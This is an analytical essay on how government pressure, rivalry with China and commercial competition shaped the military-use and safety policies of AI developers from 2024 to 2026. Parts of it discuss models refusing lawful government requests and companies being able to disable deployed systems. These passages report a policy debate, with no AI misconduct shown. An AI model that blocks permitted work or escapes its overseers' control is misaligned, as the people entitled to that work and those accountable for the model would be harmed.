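# Government pressure, geopolitical rivalry and competition as causes of change in AI developers' policies

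## What AI developers promise in public, and how a cause of change is shown

AI developers are the companies that train and release large AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and, in China, DeepSeek. Most of them publish rules on which products they will not build, which uses they forbid their customers, and when they would hold back a dangerous model. Since 2024 many developers have rewritten these rules. The companies usually say they did so because of what they have learned or because the world has changed, while critics attribute the changes to commercial motives or fear of the US government. US defence officials have held that a supplier should not limit lawful military uses.

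The rules appear in several kinds of document, and the kind determines who can change a rule and whether anyone outside the company can object.

### Four kinds of text

AI principles are a company's general public statement of what it will and will not build. Google's 2018 principles, for example, ruled out AI for weapons or surveillance until the company deleted that passage in February 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Management can rewrite such a statement overnight, and no outsider can hold the company to the old one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety documents, repeats the older point that ethics principles bind nobody until something turns them into enforceable practice.

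A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a developer's models. It is part of the terms of service, or of the licence for a downloadable model, so it is a contract, but it binds the customer rather than the developer. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six of the policies banned disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons and only seven mentioned surveillance. The developer alone decides what the policy prohibits, and Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are typical in form. They ban weapons development and real-money gambling, among other things. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of the current version, which took effect on 20 November 2026.

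A developer can suspend the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy, but its chances of winning in court are doubtful. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or model outputs, which leaves little for a licence to control. They also found that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over a breach. A usage policy also does not stop the developer from deleting a ban.

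Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. They do this mainly through if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger protections against misuse and theft. Here too, the developer writes the rules and can change them. Under the first version of the RSP, Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance, but revisions still came quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists versions from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

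Safety frameworks now have some legal force, unlike principles and usage policies. SB 53, a California law in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires them to send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. Regulators may still find little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such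 as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and phrases like "may consider" made it hard to establish whether a company had met its commitments.

Negotiated contract terms apply to a single customer. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) use its models in classified systems "for all lawful purposes". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract adds limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that refer to existing US law. The two sides rewrote the surveillance terms within three days of reaching the deal.

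Only the signatories can enforce such terms, and their powers are unequal. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a US agency can end an ordinary federal contract at its own convenience, while a contractor that objects to something must normally keep working and claim money afterwards. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules, so the remedies are whatever the parties wrote into them. Outsiders mostly cannot read the terms. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets, which left the public to take the company's description on trust.

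### Three proposed causes and their rivals

A government puts pressure on a company when officials attach a gain or a loss to what the company's rules say. The gain may be a contract. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the Pentagon as the federal government's biggest technology buyer, whose purchasing requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military. The loss may be a penalty or the threat of one. The line between hard bargaining by a customer and coercion by a state is blurry, but in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro draws it where officials turn to powers that no private buyer has, such as emergency production laws or a finding that a supplier threatens national security.

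A change in relations between states can lead AI developers to change their policies even if no official asks them to. War, or a race with a rival power, may alter what a company's leaders think their technology is for and what they expect their staff to accept. Google's leaders gave this kind of reason in 2025, when they cited "global competition" for leadership in AI and a more complex geopolitical landscape, according to *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

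Competition between companies, as a cause of policy change, is the fear that a rival with looser rules will take the customers or the technical lead. Government pressure and geopolitical rivalry can also act through it. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer the government whatever it wanted. Officials who can turn to such a supplier have little need to threaten other developers.

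Several more ordinary causes could explain a policy change instead of these three. One is technical learning. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its testing methods could not confidently establish the sixfold buffer that its policy called for before a danger threshold, and it revised the policy to note this. Another is revenue, which is easy to confuse with competition, but even a company with no rivals might drop a ban to reach the customers the ban excluded. A company may also change a policy because a new chief executive holds different views, a safety incident exposes a gap in a rule, or staff or customers protest.

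Legal duty and government pressure both come from the state, but they should be distinguished. A statute is public, applies to every company that meets its criteria, and can be challenged in court. Pressure, as used here, targets particular companies or depends on the discretion of particular officials. For example, a developer that adds a changelog because the EU code requires one is complying with a legal regime, while a developer that deletes a ban because an official has hinted at a lost contract is yielding to pressure.

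### Four tests

A factor caused a company to change a rule if, without that factor, the company would have kept the rule, or changed it later or by less. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so the evidence is always indirect.

The usage policy of Halden, an invented developer, bars police forces from using its models to identify people in video footage. On 3 November, voters in an invented country where Halden does business elect a government that promised the police better tools. On 3 December, Halden deletes the ban and records in its changelog only that it has "clarified" its rules for public bodies. Critics conclude that Halden gave in to the new government.

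Timing is the easiest thing to check, and it is most useful for ruling causes out. If Halden had deleted the ban in October, the new government's demands could not have been the cause, although Halden might have acted early because of the polls. A change that follows an event is much weaker evidence that the event caused it, because the developer may have decided on the change months before publishing it. Developers also revise their rules so often that some revision will follow almost any event. Anthropic issued a new version of the RSP in seven of the 34 months after the policy first appeared, or about one month in five. If twelve developers each changed some public rule at that pace, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so in the month after any given election is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent. Most developers revise their safety frameworks less often than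 that, but changes to usage policies and principles also count.

The same caution applies to evidence that points the other way. Zhu measured how much of each revision the developer left out of its own account of the changes. The share was 60 percent for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for those completed after. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, such as that the law achieved nothing, because the earlier group contained three revisions and the later one five.

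The company's stated reason is evidence of what it was willing to defend in public. It is strongest when it reflects badly on the company, as when a developer admits that it could not meet its own standard. Reasons that may flatter or excuse the company, such as "we have learned a great deal" or "the government made us", are weaker evidence. If Halden announced that police forces had asked for the change, that would show that it considered the requests respectable enough to mention, but not that they were decisive. Companies also often give several reasons at once. When Anthropic (2026) explained its third RSP, it cited thresholds that had proved ambiguous, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone. These reasons belong to three different causes, and the announcement gives no way to tell how much each one mattered.

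Outsiders may also explain a change differently from the developer. OpenAI described its new Pentagon surveillance terms as making its principles as clear as possible. Tillipman attributes them to a public backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Both accounts could be true. Often the developer states no reason because it doesn't mention the change. Zhu found that developers' accounts omitted 30 percent of material changes to safety frameworks, even in general terms. This figure is approximate because Zhu's coding relied on language models and one human author.

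Comparing companies exposed to different pressure gives a closer estimate of what would have happened without that pressure. Suppose that six developers sell to police forces in Halden's country and six do not. In the year before the election, one company in each group dropped a ban like Halden's. In the year after, four of the sellers did so, and one of the others. The number rose by three among the sellers and did not change among the others, so the estimated effect of exposure to the new government is three companies in six. Economists call this method difference in differences. It rules out any cause that affected all twelve companies equally, such as a discovery about what the models can do.

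This comparison has weaknesses. With groups this small, one company's decision shifts the estimate by 17 percentage points. The sellers chose to work with the police, so they may have been readier to drop the ban anyway. If Halden's change gives a developer abroad an excuse to follow, the comparison understates the effect. Real cases involve even fewer companies. Zhu could find two or more labelled versions of a safety framework for only seven developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba had published none, which rules out this comparison for those two Chinese companies. Still, comparing even two companies can show that pressure alone does not settle the outcome. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same freedom of use from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic refused while OpenAI signed.

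Internal documents and sworn testimony are the most direct evidence of why a company made a decision. If a September draft of Halden's new policy already omitted the ban, the critics' case would be much weaker. A 10 November email from the head of sales, reporting that the interior ministry would not renew its contract while the ban stood, would strongly support their case. But a single email shows only what its author thought, and the board may have had other reasons. Companies also choose which documents to release. For example, Altman's internal memo announcing the new Pentagon terms is public because he posted it himself. People who expect a lawsuit also write with one in mind. Testimony under oath is better evidence because lying carries a penalty, but a witness can be sincere and still mistaken about why a group of executives acted as it did.

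Usually only the dates and announcements are public. They can support the conclusion that pressure may have contributed to a change, but seldom a stronger one.

### Text and conduct

The changes covered so far are in what companies have written. A company can change its written policy without changing what it does, or change what it does without changing the policy.

A company can weaken its commitments about future conduct without changing its current practice. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2026 revision dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough, but left every existing safeguard in place. A company can also fail to follow a policy it has not changed. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the customary report on a model's tests and limits), although the company had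 promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

Developers sometimes change a written policy to match what they already do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy set the interval at six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but a reader who compared only the two policies would see a looser rule and learn nothing about how thoroughly Anthropic had been testing.

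Exceptions further widen the gap between published policy and practice. OpenAI's usage policy bans weapons development but lets the company exempt approved partners case by case. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply. A published ban can therefore stay unchanged while a contract lifts it for the customer whose use matters most.

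Anyone can compare dated versions of a published policy, but a company's practice is mostly hidden. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that promises a lot. If Halden had already signed a private exception with two police forces in June, its conduct changed five months before the election, and the December deletion only brought the public rule into line with it. The new government might then explain why Halden felt free to publish the change, without having influenced its decision to work with the police.

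## Rivalry with China and the end of the bans on military use, 2024–2025

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four American developers opened their models to military or intelligence work that their published rules had forbidden or not clearly allowed. Meta and Google, the last two to do so, cited international competition as a reason, and Meta named China. Google's change was the hardest to justify, because it had made its promise publicly after its own employees protested.

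### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied its image-recognition algorithms. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. The letter said Google "should not be in the business of war" (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down* (Thubron) reports more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens of resignations.

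Google decided not to renew the contract, and a few days later, on 7 June 2018, Pichai published the company's AI principles. According to Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the company had been putting together a patchwork of ethics policies for years. The protest therefore probably explains the timing and firmness of the pledge better than the idea of making one.

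The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for purposes that breach generally recognised international law or human rights;
- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

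Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written a letter from academics opposing Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong". Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* reports that he was less happy with the surveillance pledge, because countries differ over the accepted norms. Google's pledges never barred the Pentagon as a customer, and Pichai promised to keep working with governments and militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

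### Four reversals in thirteen months

OpenAI was the first to change its policy on military use. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the rewritten policy OpenAI told customers not to harm themselves or others and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example, but removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion two days later.

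OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer for everyday users, who could now build their own chatbots with the company's tools. He then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security uses that fitted its mission. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told Army Technology that the old ban on "military" use left the status of such work unclear. That may well be true, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for cybersecurity, so the lack of clarity does not explain the size of the change.

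Anthropic took a similar approach five months later. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, contained no general ban on military customers, but it prohibited producing or designing weapons, tracking people without their consent, and "battlefield management applications". It also allowed Anthropic to tailor these restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. The company's announcement of the policy in May, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), described the aim as clarity.

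Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out how the company was using the clause. Selected agencies could use its model, Claude, for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action so that diplomats could try to prevent it. They were still banned from using it for disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because governments have particular needs, missions and legal powers. The version of the exceptions published in March 2026, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, adds domestic surveillance to the uses that remain banned and lists what Anthropic weighs before it grants an exception, including how much independent and democratic oversight an agency has.

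Meta's change followed an embarrassing Reuters report of 1 November 2024. The licence for its Llama models prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers in China, some of them from the leading research academy of the country's armed forces. They had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised, though it has few ways to enforce its terms on a model that anyone can download and copy. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had added only 100,000 military dialogue records.

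Three days later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies, and their contractors, could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named 14 partner companies. One was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and another was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. He argued that a global standard for open models would emerge with or without the United States, and that it should rest on American models rather than those "from China and elsewhere". According to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

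Meta left its ban on military use in its written policies. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* was still on the company's website in 2026 with the military clause intact, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause. Someone who read only the Llama 3 policy would conclude that it barred both the US and Chinese armies from using the model.

Between 30 January and 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. The replacement text, *AI Principles*, promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the company's work in line with user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The principles no longer rule out weapons or surveillance.

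Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a company blog post, *Responsible AI*, but did not mention the deletion. In the *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, three US senators pointed this out to Pichai and asked him for the reasons. Tiku and De Vynck reported that a Google spokesperson also declined to answer the Washington Post's questions about weapons and surveillance.

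Google kept versions of some of its 2018 tests. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that it would still assess whether the benefits of a piece of work substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with international law and human rights. It would also consider whether a customer wanted custom development or widely available general-purpose technology. Google dropped its outright refusals, which had applied regardless of benefits and risks.

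### The argument that democracies should lead

Hassabis and Manyika began with the technology. Since 2018, they wrote, AI had grown from a niche research topic into something as pervasive as mobile phones, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks for it. They then turned to politics:

1. A global competition for leadership in AI is taking place, in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape.
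2. Democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights.
3. Companies, governments and organisations that share these values should therefore work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

With that as the backdrop, they said, Google was updating its principles.

Hassabis and Manyika's argument does not by itself justify ending the weapons ban. Google had said in 2018 that it would work with the military in many areas, so it could already support national security. Justifying the change would take a further premise, such as that democratic governments need weapons or surveillance tools from companies like Google, or that they will not rely on a supplier that rules out certain work. Hassabis and Manyika stated neither. Their argument also gives no reason to drop the ban on technologies whose purpose contravenes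 human rights, since respect for those rights is part of their case for democratic leadership.

A defender of lifting the bans could add that if a rival state's armed forces can call on its best AI developers and a democracy's cannot, the bans put only the democracy at a disadvantage. ChatBIT gives this argument some support, because Meta's ban had failed to stop researchers tied to the Chinese military from using its models, while on paper it barred American agencies.

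A company's ban on military use does less harm to a democracy if its armed forces can buy equally good technology elsewhere. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that Amazon and Microsoft made no similar pledge when Google made its own. If the Pentagon could turn to them, Google's refusal did the United States little harm, and ending it brought little benefit. The argument for ending such bans is stronger if only a handful of companies can build the best models and most of them refuse military work. In February 2025, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already open to defence or intelligence work.

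Ten days after the change, Hassabis himself told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He added that rules to control AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). These concerns are compatible with wanting democracies to lead, since someone who doubts that the world will agree on rules may reasonably want them in front. But a company that loosens its own limits because of a race also gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs.

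### Dates, reasons and comparisons

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had dropped its military ban a year earlier, and Anthropic had published its exceptions in June 2024, so his administration's demands cannot have caused either change. Meta made its announcement on 4 November 2024, the day before Trump won the election. Only Google acted after the inauguration. It did so fifteen days later, and AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stressed that timing.

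Between the inauguration and Google's change, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek also unsettled the American industry with an assistant that matched US competitors at a fraction of the cost. Share prices fell sharply, as Marcus recounts in *Google removes guidelines barring its AI from being used in surveillance*. The timing is consistent with Google responding to either the new president or stronger Chinese competition. But Google published the revised principles alongside its annual report on responsible AI and an update of its safety framework, so it may have decided on the change months earlier and waited for the report to announce it.

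In 2017, a year before Google made its pledge, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Because the rivalry already existed, it can explain the reversals only if something sharpened it between 2018 and 2024. For Meta the obvious candidate is the Reuters story, which may have hastened its announcement. But three days was too short a time to line up 14 partners, and Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the same day as Clegg that its engineers had already built Llama into one of their tools. The work with contractors must therefore have begun while Meta's public rule still forbade it.

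OpenAI and Anthropic explained their changes in terms of clarity and useful work for government, and neither mentioned China or a race. Of the four companies, Meta was the first to cite rivalry, in November 2024, after OpenAI and Anthropic had already loosened their rules. Their changes show that a developer could relax its limits on military or intelligence work without offering that justification, though executives may have had China in mind earlier and preferred not to say so.

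China may have mattered to Meta for another reason. Deccan Herald reported, citing two people with knowledge of the company, that Meta's executives feared harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had heightened this fear. Once its models had turned up in Chinese military research, Meta had good reason to show Washington that they serve the American military too. If this account is right, Meta was responding to action it expected from its own government, and the Chinese research mattered because it made that action more likely. Two unnamed sources are thin evidence, but their account is less flattering to Meta than Clegg's, which is a reason to take it seriously.

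Comparing the companies is of limited help in judging the effect of rivalry with China, because all four are American and face the same Chinese competitors, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. They differed in how far they loosened their policies. OpenAI kept a ban on developing weapons. Anthropic kept that ban and several others, and allowed exceptions one customer at a time. Meta kept its whole policy for everyone except the agencies and contractors it had chosen, while Google's principles retained no ban on any particular application. Rivalry with China might explain why all four loosened their policies within thirteen months, but it cannot explain why some went further than others.

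### Contracts and imitation

The Pentagon was interested in these models before any of the four changed its rules. In November 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the department's approach to innovation, although she thought most available products were too immature to meet its ethical principles. Two months later OpenAI narrowed its ban on military use. Palazzolo observed at the time, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that the change could open a lucrative defence market to the company.

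Defence work followed the policy changes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on technology to defend against drones. Anthropic began to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through a platform owned by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and hosted on Amazon's cloud, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 Anthropic had built a separate set of models, Claude Gov, which agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using for classified work.

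A wish for government customers therefore fits all four cases, and it doesn't depend on a new president or a Chinese breakthrough. For Google, though, the money alone looks like a weak motive. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, according to the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. The contracts that the Pentagon awarded to developers in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, or less than 0.3 percent of that sum. Becoming a supplier to a very large buyer may have mattered more than the first contract. Google was also interested in such work before 2025. The senators' letter cites a Wired article from November 2021 headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". If Google was already seeking Pentagon work then, the deletion brought its principles closer to what it was already doing.

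A week after Google dropped its weapons ban, No Tech For Apartheid, a group of employees campaigning against the company's government work, blamed the change on military contracts and a wish to please the Trump administration. The group's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) also reported that Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of personnel, had told staff that the company was ending its diversity programmes to protect government contracts from "risk". If the report is accurate, contracts were shaping company policy that same week. But the report comes from a campaign group, and Cicconi was explaining a decision about diversity programmes, so her message is only indirect evidence about the weapons ban.

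Imitation probably made it easier for each successive company to loosen its limits on military work. In 2018 Google could win praise, and keep some of its staff, by refusing work that Amazon and Microsoft would accept. By early 2025 an engineer who objected to defence work could no longer avoid it by leaving Google for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Decoder's *Google signals openness to AI defense contracts, dropping previous restrictions* described Google as joining other major developers that already worked with defence contractors. The evidence for imitation is mostly the order in which the companies changed their policies, and imitation does not explain the details of those changes. If Google had simply copied OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have kept a ban on weapons.

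### Objections and replies

Critics of OpenAI's change focused on its narrower wording. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers in 2022, told The Intercept that the company had replaced safety with legal compliance. She pointed out that much of warfare is lawful, and said that biased, error-prone models would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected to separating the weapon from the system around it, because a company could help run the command and control behind a strike and still claim to have no part in developing or using weapons.

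Felix replied that the ban on developing weapons or injuring people applied to every customer, including the military. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, the question Suchman's objection depended on. OpenAI later described its work with Anduril as purely defensive. It is also unclear how much protection the old wording had given. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban on military use, and some US military personnel already appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

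AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) argued that Meta's decision created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Clegg had written that countries were responsible for using AI for national security ethically and in line with international law, and he cited a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many of its allies had endorsed. On that view, Meta need not judge what an agency does with its model, whereas a developer's own ban on military use assumes that it should.

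Human-rights organisations saw Google's reversal as proof that voluntary promises do not last. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) predicted a "race to the bottom" and called for enforceable law. It conceded that outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed its old principles, but said employees had at least been able to cite them when opposing a project. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance, drone strikes and rapid target selection. He asked the company to restore its commitment and governments to pass binding rules. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) dismissed the mention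 of human rights that Google kept as "almost meaningless".

Google's leaders have replied to critics mainly by repeating that democracies deserve support. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told a staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to Thubron. Hassabis said he was comfortable with this, since it made sense to help democratically elected governments in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The 2018 principles would have allowed defensive work in both fields, and few of the critics had attacked it. He did not explain why the company needed to be free to build weapons.

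Alex Turner, a researcher who has since left DeepMind, objects to a different step in the argument. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he accepts that democracies should cooperate, but argues that a company can work with Western democracies to "beat China" without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration. He also reports Hassabis as insisting that Google's principles "haven't changed". Their wording has changed since 2018, but Hassabis may have meant the values behind them, or the wording since 2025.

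Staff protest has much less influence than it had in 2018, when it helped to end Google's part in Maven. In April 2026 more than 600 employees urged Pichai to reject classified work for the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that Google signed a contract for such work the same day. The petition was far smaller than the one against Maven, and its signatories could no longer appeal to a published weapons ban. Biddle's (2026) *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts.

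## The demand for "all lawful uses" in defence contracts

The contract Google signed in April 2026 contained a term the Pentagon had wanted from its AI suppliers since January. The term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, including uses the developer's own rules forbid. Officials and companies call it "any lawful use", "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes". A developer can agree to it without changing its published policy.

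### How a contract overrides a published policy

Ordinary customers accept a developer's usage policy along with its standard terms, but a large buyer negotiates its own contract, which may refer to those terms and also contradict them. An order-of-precedence clause resolves such contradictions by ranking the documents that make up the deal. For example, a developer's policy may ban tracking people without their consent, while the contract licenses an agency to use the model for any lawful purpose. If the contract ranks above the policy, the agency may do any tracking that the law allows without breaching the agreement.

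In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US civilian agencies, drafted a clause of this kind, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and took precedence over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement. Because a licence does not stop a model from refusing requests it was trained to turn down, the draft also said that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain a model.

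The draft also reached developers that had no contract with the government. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have to vouch for its AI provider, with which it has only a click-through agreement. GSA softened the draft in June after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised draft limits the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

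### The prototype agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon had contracts with the main developers before it asked for those contracts to allow "all lawful uses". In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks in several steps. Few other details were public until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted.

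Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements include a provision for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other. The companies also agreed to forecast the dangers their next models might pose, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.

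By mid-2025, all four companies had agreed to build military tools under contracts that still left room for a company's own limits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* notes that Anthropic's original contract had no "all lawful use" clause, that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts, and that the Pentagon asked for it later.

### The strategy of January 2026

The request followed from an AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued as a memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks the second instruction can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful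 request also limits lawful use.

Hegseth justified the strategy by rivalry, though he named no rival country. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not reliably doing what people intend). Meta and Google had cited international competition when they loosened their own rules. In 2026 a government customer used the same argument to justify what it required of developers, which makes the effects of rivalry and of government pressure very hard to separate.

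### Why officials reject a supplier's limits

Officials argue that existing limits are enough. US law restricts military surveillance of Americans, and a 2023 Pentagon directive, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), requires autonomous weapons to let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use the company's model for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* reports that it would accept only the limits that US law required.

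They also object to giving a company authority over military decisions. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump wrote that public trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The chain runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president and a president can dismiss a general, but neither can remove the head of an AI company, so an executive who could stop a lawful operation would hold a power that no voter had granted. Khlaaf, a critic of OpenAI's military work, shares some of this unease. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

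Officials also had a more practical fear, that a supplier might withdraw its model during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that earlier contracts contained dozens of restrictions that could halt a mission if someone breached them, according to the news aggregator Particle News. A government lawyer later told a court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. The company replied that it cannot control its models once they run in classified settings, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports.

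In this dispute, the Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. Trump's memorandum deals with control. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. But it does not require agencies to demand all lawful uses, as The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) notes.

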